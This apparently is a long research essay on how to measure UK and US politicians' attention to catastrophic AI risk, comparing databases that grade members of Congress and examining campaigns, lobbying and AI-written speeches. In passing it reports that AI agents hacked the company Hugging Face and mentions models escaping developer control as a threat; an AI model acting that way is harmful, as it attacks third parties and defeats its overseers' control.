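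One pledge can't show how well pledges predict AI laws. In this case, the wording was a better guide to whether a law would follow than the number of mentions. The government went from "introducing" binding rules to "seeking to establish" them, and then to legislating "where necessary". Burnham gave AI risk far more attention in November than when he took office, but still didn't commit to a bill.

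### Whose view a minister gives

Under the convention of collective responsibility, UK ministers must defend the government's agreed policy in public or resign. Officials also draft most of ministers' written answers. Coders should therefore record a ministerial statement as the government's position.

Baroness Lloyd gave much the same government line on superintelligence in two answers six weeks apart, which was to watch the problem closely without promising new rules. In a written answer on 17 December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but also mentioned "considerable debate and uncertainty". On 26 January 2026, asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligence, she began by saying that it was "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether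 it is achievable". She went on to say that the government's AI Security Institute was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control. A coder who read only the first phrase quoted from each answer might wrongly conclude that she had become more sceptical.

Narayan's remarks that autumn are even easier to misread. At Labour's conference he said that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer Breese quotes, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law", since a developer that trains on unlicensed material mainly risks being sued. An LLM coding the speech might record Narayan as a supporter of a ban, when he was explaining why he saw no need for a new law.

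A prime minister has more influence over the government's position, so Burnham's statements are better evidence of where policy is going. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him in July. In September the UK had not signed a Finland-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). By the end of November Burnham wanted every country to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This looks like a change of position, though the declaration also included a call for mandatory measures before companies release a model, and the government may have objected only to those.

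*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Burnham passed on advice from the AI Security Institute, which believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also said in his own words that the world was at a "tipping point", and only this second remark clearly states his government's position.

### What Congress has enacted

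Laws show what a majority was willing to pass, which is usually much less than individual members propose. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, collects AI laws and policies in a database called AGORA and tags them by subject. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) uses it to analyse 147 AI-related laws and provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025.

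Most of the 147 commission studies, assess AI systems, fund research and training, bring people together or call for further guidance. Very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. Fewer of the 147 mention risks or harms than propose ways to support or study AI, which Narayanan and Rathinam say may mean that Congress cares more about using AI than about its downsides.

They also distinguish risks from harms. They define a risk as a characteristic that makes an AI system more or less dangerous, such as bias or poor reliability, and a harm as a real-world consequence. About twice as many provisions address risks as address harms. The most common risk category is security, followed by reliability and safety.

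Narayanan and Rathinam don't report a category for catastrophic AI risk, so their figures can't show how much of this lawmaking concerned it. Their nearest example is a required review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks. They count it under safety, along with efforts to make military systems work without GPS, so a researcher who used that category to measure concern about catastrophe would count both.

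Most of the 147 come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which helps explain why security ranks first. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has gone through this bill. The totals also depend on how researchers divide up the bill. The Emerging Technology Observatory found 37 AI-related sections in the act signed in December 2025, while *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI-related provisions in the same act.

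### Signals that cost more

An action says more about a politician's commitment if someone who didn't share that commitment would find it too costly. The usual order, from cheapest to most expensive, is roughly this:

| Signal | Cost to the politician | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Social media post | A few minutes, often of a staffer's time | The subject was in the news |
| Speech | Scarce speaking time and a lasting record | A frontbencher had to respond |
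| Signature | A name next to wording that opponents can quote | A colleague or campaigner asked |
| Sponsoring a bill | Staff time and a public link to the proposal | The sponsor wanted publicity and knew the bill would fail |
| Vote | Punishment by the party for rebelling, and responsibility for the result | The party gave instructions, or the bill was mostly about something else |

In a hypothetical parliament of 500 members, 100 are committed to restricting advanced AI. Sixty of them post about the danger, as do 120 of the other 400, so only a third of those who post are committed. Fifteen committed members and four others sponsor a bill. Sponsorship therefore has high precision, since about 79% of the sponsors are committed, but low recall, since it misses 85 of the 100 committed members.

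The order can change with the circumstances. Voting with one's party carries almost no political risk, while a governing-party backbencher who signs a letter that the prime minister dislikes may face consequences later. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, and the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers could not have signed without breaking with government policy. A count of bill sponsors could not have reached 70, because the Commons allows at most 12 names on a bill. The US House has no such limit, so comparing sponsor numbers between the two countries would be misleading.

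Votes are the rarest signal of attention, because most bills never reach one. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues found 32 roll calls on AI bills in US state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, with more than 1,700 votes. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support bills that protected consumers from AI. The parties did not clearly divide on the other AI bills, which mostly promoted economic development. The data end before the release of ChatGPT and exclude bills that never came to a final vote.

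Large bills make votes harder to interpret. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill, and the Senate later removed it, as the Emerging Technology Observatory recounts. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates the opposition to it, because the 99 included Sen. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it and voted for removal once it was clear that he had lost.

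## Databases of what each member of Congress has said

Speeches, hearings and bills each cover only part of what a politician does in public. In 2026 several people tried to combine them by gathering everything each member of Congress had said about AI and giving the member a single grade. Such a database suits campaigners and voters, who usually want to know about a person rather than a speech.

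### How three databases work

Zephaniah Roe, a University of Chicago student who writes online as zroe1, published *What Washington says about AGI* on 16 January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an LLM from Anthropic, searched the web for statements by each member of Congress. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on three scales: how "AGI-pilled" they were (slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously), how much they worried about existential risk, and how much competition with China shaped their views. Roe excluded the 151 members without substantial quotations, leaving about 384. Roughly 20 of them were AGI-pilled, and the post names 21. Repeating the analysis would cost about $300.

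In June 2026, Anusha Mathur collected statements and bills for NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, and classified members herself as critical of AI, positive about it or mixed. Sponsoring a bill for more safeguards or making a sceptical remark usually put a member under "critical". Sen. Ron Wyden, for example, warned that without new AI rules the executive branch could trample on Americans' privacy. Calls for deregulation, such as an article by Sen. Mike Lee in favour of easier permits for AI infrastructure, usually counted as "positive". Mathur found enough material for 256 members, just under half of Congress, although her party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, less than 15% took the opposite view.

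Oz Amram's AI Risk Record, which builds on Roe's post, covers the Congress that meets in January 2027. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 representatives with an A or a B, the grades for statements that took catastrophic risk seriously. Claude graded everyone first, then Amram checked nearly all the senators' grades and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly. The site also lists members' positions on four safety topics, and Amram plans to update it weekly.

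Amram says a similar site, DConAI, covers more topics and charts support over time. Roe recalls that it collects posts from X. Amram, who did not work on DConAI, thinks it has had less human review and has asked its creators about merging the two sites.

| | Roe | Mathur | Amram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Subject of the grade | AGI, existential risk and China | Attitude to AI in general | Catastrophic risk |
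| Who gave the grade | GPT-4o, with spot checks by Roe | Mathur, who then consulted members' offices | Claude, with corrections by Amram |
| Membership | Sitting Congress | Sitting Congress | Next Congress |
| Main result | About 20 members take AGI seriously | Most Republicans positive, most Democrats critical | 162 members take catastrophic risk seriously |

### Why party mattered in one database and not in another

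Roe plotted the AGI scores against ideology scores from GovTrack, a site that tracks Congress, and saw no obvious partisan split. Five months later, Mathur found that views on AI largely followed party lines. Both findings can be right, because a member who expects AGI may be alarmed or enthusiastic. Roe listed Rep. Nancy Mace because she warned that if America falls behind China in the AI race, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Mathur found the same concern about China among Republicans who saw AI as a force for good and wanted the government not to interfere with it.

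The party split appears in Roe's own data once the question is about danger. Roe attached a short note to each of the 21 names, and sorting them by party gives these totals:

| Members on Roe's list | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take AGI seriously | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Of these, worried about safety, at least possibly | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Of these, mainly or only worried about losing the race | 1 | 6 | 0 |

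The numbers are small, but they fit Roe's plot for existential risk. Most of the highest-scoring members in that plot were Democrats, and the rest looked like noise.

Roe also thought that moderates might be less worried than members at either extreme, because the plot looked like a U "if you squint at it". A reader pointed out that the plot could have this shape even if moderates were just as likely to worry, because there are fewer of them. For example, if there were 40 moderates and 200 members on each side, and 5% of every group were worried, the plot would show two worried moderates and ten worried members on each side. Roe still suspects that the pattern is real but accepts that there is no strong evidence for it.

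Mathur's categories include views about regulation, which the two parties disagreed on long before ChatGPT. Rep. Troy Downing, a Republican, told her that the other side wanted "a heavier hand in regulation". Some of the split she found may reflect members' views on regulating business in general. That older disagreement can't explain all of it, though, because in 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Magaziner, a Democrat, told Mathur that President Trump's hands-off approach had since set back cooperation.

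### Asking members to check their labels

Mathur emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her classification. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Even if all 48 were among the 256 members she had classified, about four-fifths of those 256 gave neither.

Democrats' communications staff told her that "critical" was an oversimplification and that their bosses wanted to encourage innovation as well as protect the public. As a result, she moved about a dozen members, including Dave Min, to "mixed". They made up about 9% of the Democrats in the database. Without these changes, nearly 70% of the database's Democrats would have counted as critical, about the same as the share of Republicans who counted as positive.

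Hardly anyone asked to move the other way. One Democrat objected to the label "positive". The only Republican request came from a staffer who said their boss was very positive about AI, not mixed.

Mathur may simply have misclassified the dozen Democrats at first, since under her rules a single remark could make a member "critical". Min's warning of a "revolution" was as much a criticism of Congress as of AI. Rep. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat at the same roundtable, was hopeful that AI would cure diseases and boost the economy, but also pictured a future in which "the house is on fire" because Congress had failed to act (Office of Rep. Dave Min). Anyone who found only one of those remarks would have misjudged him. A politician can also want safeguards without being hostile to AI.

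The first labels may instead have been fair, and the offices may have softened their position once a reporter was about to publish it. Mathur leaned toward this explanation, seeing "a clear discomfort among some Democrats in being seen as fully anti-AI". Those Democrats had reasons to be uncomfortable. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described the party as divided that month between compromise and sweeping regulation, so a label could place a member in one camp. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution also told Mathur that the AI industry was putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the elections.

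The one-sided pattern of complaints is weaker evidence of softening than it seems. "Critical" sounds less flattering than "positive", so offices would object to it more often even if both labels were equally accurate. And if one sceptical remark was enough for a member to be labelled "critical", honest mistakes would have been concentrated in that category.

Researchers could test the two explanations by giving coders everything the dozen Democrats had published before Mathur's email, but not their replies. If the coders mostly chose "mixed", the first labels were wrong, but if they mostly chose "critical", the offices had softened their positions. For Min, miscoding seems the better explanation, because his original remark fits either label and his reply still listed safety and jobs as concerns. His case is weak evidence about the other Democrats whose labels changed, because Mathur doesn't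 quote what they said before and after.

Consulting members' offices changed the kind of evidence behind some of the labels. The first labels were based on what members had said without knowing that anyone would classify them, while the revised labels also used what their staff said after seeing the first ones. A database that kept both versions would let readers see how much the labels had changed.

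### Why the January and November totals are not a trend

Amram's 162 members are about eight times Roe's 20 from ten months earlier, but this doesn't show that concern grew eightfold, because the two totals would differ even if nobody had said anything new. Some growth is likely, though. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers reacted in September to a departing Anthropic researcher's warning. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* noted that they included members who don't often weigh in forcefully on AI.

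First, they measure different things, since a member can take catastrophic risk seriously without being interested in AGI. Sen. Amy Klobuchar's proposed bill, for example, deals with nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible, and a member can support it without having a view on when AI will match humans.

Amram's threshold also appears to be lower. Roe listed only the members who stood out, whereas Amram's total includes everyone with a B. Roe's list did not include Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, who has a B from Amram, or Senator Chris Van Hollen, who has an A for statements such as "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today."

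Amram collects posts from X, while Roe relied on Claude's web search. When a reader of *What Washington says about AGI* suggested searching X separately, Roe agreed that this might have been more accurate.

Finally, replacing Republicans with Democrats could raise the total without any individual member becoming more worried. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control the next Congress, and most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk in Roe's data were Democrats.

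To measure a trend, a researcher would apply one set of grading rules to statements made before each date, and include only members who served throughout. Part of this is already possible, because Roe published all the quotations in a single file that someone could grade by Amram's rules. The early figure might still be too low, because regrading would not recover statements that the January search missed.

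### From scattered quotations to one grade

Grading a member of Congress, unlike counting speeches, requires deciding how to combine their statements. Suppose a member has made 40 statements about AI, one of which warns of human extinction. The member will be graded as worried if the grade is based on their strongest statement, but not if it is based on their typical one. When an LLM reads all 40 and returns a single score, readers can't tell how much the warning counted.

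Letting the strongest statement decide also favours members who talk a lot. If each statement about AI independently has a 2% chance of sounding like a warning of catastrophe, the chance that a member has made at least one after n statements is:

chance of at least one warning = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

That comes to 18% for a member with ten statements and 87% for one with 100, although both are equally likely to give a warning each time they speak. This might partly explain why 42% of senators but 28% of representatives have an A or a B from Amram, since senators generally get more press coverage. Amram also checked the House less thoroughly, which could have affected the gap.

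Some grades are based on very little evidence. Roe's post describes Sen. Josh Hawley as concerned about safety and quotes him saying "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", which doesn't mention AI. Hawley has criticised AI forcefully elsewhere, so the grade may be right, but a reader couldn't confirm it from that quotation. Roe says that Jill Tokuda's place on the list is based on very limited public statements, and quotes one, a question she asked a witness at the China committee hearing in June 2025.

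That hearing also shows that the results can be uneven. Of the seven members whose remarks Transformer singled out, Roe's list includes Tokuda, Krishnamoorthi and Moran but omits Johnson, Dunn, Khanna and Moulton. Yet Johnson told the hearing, "Anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not paying attention." Either Claude didn't find his remark or GPT-4o gave him a lower score than it gave Tokuda.

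Web searches tend to return what other sites have quoted or linked to, which favors prominent members. Loffredo and Yun (2024) warn that LLMs used to study Congress can give incorrect, outdated or irrelevant information and rely on sources that aren't credible. They propose connecting the models to databases the researcher has chosen, and Loffredo and Yun (2025) provide sample code for CongressRA, a research assistant that works this way. False quotations seem to have been a smaller problem in Roe's project. Roe checked many quotations and reported very few errors, but such checks can't reveal statements the search missed.

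Collecting everything from a fixed set of sources avoids the bias towards prominent members. America's Political Pulse, a tool from the Polarization Research Lab, tracks the public statements of all 535 members, including newsletters and posts on X, according to Dartmouth's *New Tool Tracks What Members of Congress Say and Do*. The tool's *Elected Official Monitoring* (2024) reported a total of 1.5 million items in just under two years, or about 2,800 per member. Its categories include personal attacks and bipartisanship, but none is specifically about AI. Still, a researcher could use a collection like this to calculate what share of a member's statements concerned catastrophic risk, which isn't possible with Roe's and Amram's databases because they lack the total number of statements.

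Schumer's B leaves out much of his work on AI because no search could find it. As majority leader, he organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators, and the Senate released no comprehensive record of them, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026).

Old statements are another problem, because they stay online after a member's position changes. Roe marked Rep. Dan Crenshaw as "maybe" concerned about safety based on a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will kill everyone. Ted Cruz led the push for a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and called AI "scary stuff" on television in September 2026. A database that dates every quotation can show both positions, but a single grade can reflect only one of them or a point in between.

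### Noise, rules and hopes

GPT-4o's scores are noisy, as Roe acknowledges. To reduce the noise, Roe averaged the model's possible answers, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. If the model gives a 60% chance to a score of 90 and a 40% chance to a score of 30, the result is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66. This removes the randomness of sampling a single answer, but it can make a member look moderately concerned when neither likely answer was moderate. It also doesn't help if the model consistently misreads a certain kind of statement.

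Scoring errors affect a list of names more than a total. For example, if 20 of the 384 members Roe scored took AGI seriously, and the scoring found 80% of them but wrongly added 2% of the others, the list would contain 16 correct names and about seven wrong ones. The total of 23 would be close to the true figure, but nearly a third of the names would be wrong. A campaigner who used the list to choose whom to meet would notice the errors sooner than a journalist who reported only the total.

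The scoring rules can also give the same score to a lack of attention and to a position. On Roe's scale for competition with China, a member scores zero either for never mentioning China or for thinking that relations with China are irrelevant to AI.

Roe and Amram also have hopes for the results. Amram called the number of senators taking existential risk seriously "encouraging" and thinks getting Congress to act in 2027 is feasible. Roe found it "troubling" that the most worried members were mostly Democrats, because a partisan divide would make debate harder. He suggested using similar research to find the best campaign to work on in each state. Neither seems to have hidden unwelcome results, and Roe released the code and quotations. Still, someone who hopes for a high count may look harder for a reason to raise a C than to lower a B. A second person could grade the same quotations without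 seeing the names or Claude's grades, and Roe and Amram could then publish how often the two sets of grades matched.

A commenter on Roe's post who had recently started working in politics warned against relying on statements at all, since a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. OpenPolicy AI, a site that scores senators, tries to address this by counting votes and bill sponsorships as well as statements. Claude classifies each item, and a fixed formula turns the classifications into a score for agreement with five principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. OpenPolicy AI's *All Politicians* lists the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Maggie Hassan at 100%, and Elizabeth Warren, who wants Congress to regulate the industry, at 85%. The principles include transparency, accountability and inclusive growth, so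 a senator can score highly without mentioning catastrophic risk.

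## How events, campaigns and speechwriters change the record

A politician who has worried about AI for years may say nothing in public until a news story prompts a comment, a campaigner asks for a signature or a staff member drafts a speech. The count of worried politicians then rises by one, although nobody has changed their mind. This could have happened in both the US Congress and the UK Parliament in 2026, for different reasons.

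### Congress in September 2026

In early September, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, most of Congress was silent about the attack. For *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) asked people on Capitol Hill whether Congress would respond and mostly heard "I'll tell you if I have something". The Senate was in recess, House members were leaving to campaign for the midterm elections, and requests for hearings had not led to any.

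On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had left Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might kill everyone before 2030, and several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Three days later, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. They asked for very different things:

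- Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Rep. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted a new federal regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation.
- Sen. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, each wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face attack.
- Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted "prudent policymaking" and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

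President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the US lose the race with China, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. In the same week, Sen. Ted Cruz called AI "scary stuff" on television and shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that fund liberal causes, as Hindustan Times reported. He could therefore be counted as both a worried senator and a sceptical one.

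Most members fell into neither group. Even if "dozens" meant 100, that would be less than a fifth of Congress. Some of the members who stayed quiet disagreed with Coxon. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong", but would say so only anonymously. The lawmaker also supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject. A coder who treated support for the committee as a sign of worry would have misread this member.

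Counting bills would also exaggerate the effect of the resignation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* described five bills in mid-September. Members had introduced two of them in July, including one that would make developers keep a "kill switch" for their systems. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar had announced the third, a ban on superintelligence, five days before Coxon's post. Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the fourth the day after the post, but cited the Hugging Face attack. The resignation may have influenced the fifth, a revision of a 2023 bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that the resignation was the senators' main motive for reviving it.

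### Three explanations for the surge

Members may have spoken because they learned something from Coxon's post. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, called the post a "wake-up call" and said that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. But this can't explain everyone who spoke. Blumenthal, for example, had already chaired the hearings in 2023 and 2024 at which Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and a former OpenAI employee testified.

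Speaking may also have become safer, because members who had been afraid of sounding foolish could now quote Anthropic's staff. From 12 September they could also quote its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for slower development. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

Or voters and reporters may have demanded a response. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." AP reported a poll that month in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The exit poll is weak evidence that voters wanted to hear about human extinction, because the question combined AI with data centres,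 and much of the opposition to data centres is about electricity bills and noise.

These explanations are compatible, and different members may have had different reasons. They do lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Who should change most | After the news moves on | Private view in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members learned something | Those who knew little about AI | Most keep raising the risk | Little concern |
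| It became safer to speak | Those who were already worried | They continue unless speaking becomes risky again | Concern |
| Voters and press demanded a response | Those in close elections | Most stop after polling day | Could be anything |

The Senate is a good place to test whether electoral pressure drove the surge. About a third of its seats are up for election in a normal cycle, on a schedule unrelated to senators' views on AI. If it did, statements should have risen more among senators on the ballot in November than among those who weren't. Comparing retiring members with colleagues in close races would be another test, though retiring members differ in other ways, such as age.

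Trump's posts on 14 September could help show whether Republicans had spoken up because they felt safe doing so or because they had learned something alarming. The posts made it riskier for Republicans to express alarm and probably did little to deter Democrats. Republicans who had spoken up because they felt safe should have become quieter after that date. Those who had learned something alarming would have had less reason to stop, although some might have kept their new worry to themselves.

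Any test would also need to account for the Senate's recess. The Senate returned on 14 September, so floor speeches on almost every subject would have risen from August's level. Posts on X are a better measure for these weeks, because members can publish them during the recess.

### What happened in October and November

Nobody appears to have published a month-by-month count of members' statements about AI risk, so it is unclear whether the number fell. Both chambers were away until after the election on 3 November, so fewer speeches in the Congressional Record in October would not be evidence that members had become less concerned.

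Monthly policy roundups give some clues about what members were doing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and that Congress left to campaign without passing either. In October the main news came from outside Congress. The White House set up a task force, the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies disclosed new incidents, according to the same team's *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

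After the election, members turned much of their attention to Nvidia. By 1 December, the four newest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of promised investigations concerned Nvidia, Google's treatment of schools and government surveillance, and none concerned losing control of AI. A search for "AI" or "chips" would probably show that attention remained high, while a search for "extinction" might show a sharp fall.

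Concern about advanced AI persisted, however. Rep. Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence the day after the election, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Lau and colleagues report in their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. This activity suggests that electoral pressure doesn't explain everything, since members could have dropped the subject after the election. But Sanders had been raising it long before September, and Moran, one of the caucus's chairs, had asked about AI risks in June 2025. The members who first spoke in September would be more informative, but nobody seems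 to have tracked them.

That same week, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure US campaign to halt the development of the most advanced AI. If statements rise again in early 2027, researchers will have to separate the effect of such campaigns from the effects of new incidents and a new Congress.

### ControlAI's campaign in the UK

ControlAI's staff ask parliamentarians for a meeting, brief them on superintelligence and invite them to add their names to a public statement. The list of supporters had passed 100 by February 2026, about 17 months after the briefings began, or roughly six new names a month. At the end of July it had more than 125 (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*), or about five new names a month since February. These totals are rounded, but one would expect a steady rise from a group that can hold only so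 many meetings a month. The rise would look much the same whether concern among other parliamentarians was growing, falling or staying level.

Signatures can also spread from one parliamentarian to another. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads the campaign with ControlAI, so some of her colleagues may sign because she asked and they trust her. About one lawmaker in three signed after García Martínez's early briefings. At that rate, her 126 in-person briefings of parliamentarians would have produced 42 signatures. Either later briefings persuaded a much larger share of lawmakers, or many people signed by another route.

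The campaign has also influenced speeches. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. He said he was grateful for ControlAI's support in preparing his speech (Hansard, 2026). He then asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban.

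Eleven other peers spoke before Lord Leong replied for the government. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, credited "helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers" for her understanding that nobody had a technical solution in sight. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park didn't mention the group, but he too asked the government to acknowledge the existential risk and then to support a prohibition on superintelligence. He said many in the room had already called for one.

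Fairfax, Goldsmith and Ritchie all cited a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies. Baroness Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because others had already used them. The overlap could come from a shared briefing, but the statement is famous enough that three people could easily have chosen it separately.

Fairfax's speech is still good evidence of what he thinks. He told the committee that he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and again two years before this debate. Both speeches came before ControlAI began its briefings. It would be strange to discount his concern because he had help with the latest speech, just as it would be to discount a minister's policy because civil servants drafted the announcement. Not everyone followed the campaign's line, either. Cass thought Fairfax's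 five-year window for action was too optimistic. The Green Party's Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle began by saying she was sceptical about artificial general intelligence, then talked mainly about power cuts and damaged cables.

The case against taking the count at face value is that a campaign can raise it by getting more politicians who are already worried to speak. Suppose 200 members of a parliament are privately worried about AI risk, and each has a 2% chance of making a speech about it in a given year. The expected total is four speeches. If a campaign briefs 100 of them and helps with drafts, raising their chance to 20%, the expected total becomes 22. The count is then five and a half times as high, even though every speech is sincere and nobody's beliefs have changed.

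A debate multiplies this effect. ControlAI helped Fairfax with one speech, but his question led twelve other people to speak, including a sceptic and a government representative who had to reply. A measure of attention would count all thirteen speakers. A briefing may also persuade someone, as Ritchie's remark suggests. A higher count would then reflect a real change in belief, but the total alone can't show how often that happened.

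Bills can come from campaigners too. ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The group has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Sanders's proposed ban, like Sobel's, defines superintelligence partly by its ability to undermine human authorities, but this doesn't show that ControlAI was involved in the American bill. A researcher who finds such bans in several parliaments should still check who drafted them before treating them as independent signs of concern.

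### Industry lobbying

Companies and their trade groups spend money opposing these campaigns, and their effect is harder to see. A speaker may thank a campaign in Hansard for help with a speech, but Hansard has no trace of a speech that a member decided not to give after meeting a lobbyist. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI and other companies have publicly welcomed oversight while at times warning privately against rules they considered too burdensome.

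Industry influence doesn't always reduce talk of catastrophe. In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to a few congressional offices. The draft would let the government ask a court to block a model that created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI safety advocates argued that it was weaker than an existing bipartisan bill and would override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would reconsider parts of it. If a member introduced a bill like this, a coder would correctly record it as being about catastrophic AI risk, even though critics saw it as a step backwards.

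Other lobbying tries to shift attention from safety to cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one national standard in place of separate state laws. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the group's estimate that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, which depends on the group's own assumptions. The figure is unusual enough that it would be easy to trace if members began using it in speeches.

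Campaign spending and personal investments provide weaker evidence of influence. Industry political groups have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, but mostly in one-sided races, and their spending has sometimes cancelled out. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* cites a count of at least 105 members whose households hold AI-related investments, 44 of them on relevant committees. Some members with large holdings have still supported stronger regulation. A researcher could check whether the 105 were less likely than similar colleagues to speak up in September.

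### Shared drafts and chatbots

Politicians often use words that someone else wrote. Their staff draft speeches, parties circulate suggested lines, outside groups send briefings before debates, and chatbots now write some of the text. When several members use the same draft, counting each version as a separate expression of concern can make one author's view look widely shared.

Joint letters are the simplest example of how the right count depends on what is being measured. Casar and 36 other House Democrats signed a letter about Google in November. It counts as one text in a measure of how much Congress wrote about the subject, but as 37 positions in a count of members who support an investigation.

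Parties can't always spread their preferred wording. Trump decided in the autumn that AI should be called "Super Intelligence". *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Washington Post analysis of a sample of recent posts by Republican politicians, in which only one in 12 used the term. Even this limited uptake is a problem for keyword searches, because a Republican who praises "super intelligence" may now mean any kind of AI. A rise in the term after September could therefore reflect only a change of label.

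Decker made the best available estimate of AI-written text in Congress, using the detector Pangram. It classified about 3% of floor speeches and 26% of extensions of remarks (the section for undelivered material) as largely AI-written. Including texts with some AI assistance almost doubled the measured use. There appears to be no comparable estimate for the UK Parliament.

The figure for floor speeches is less reliable than the figure for extensions. If the detector caught 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the true shares at about 2% of floor speeches and 28% of extensions. If it wrongly flagged 3% of human texts, the estimate would fall to zero for floor speeches but only to about 26% for extensions. One of Decker's readers doubted the company's claim to avoid false positives, which matters far more for the floor-speech figure.

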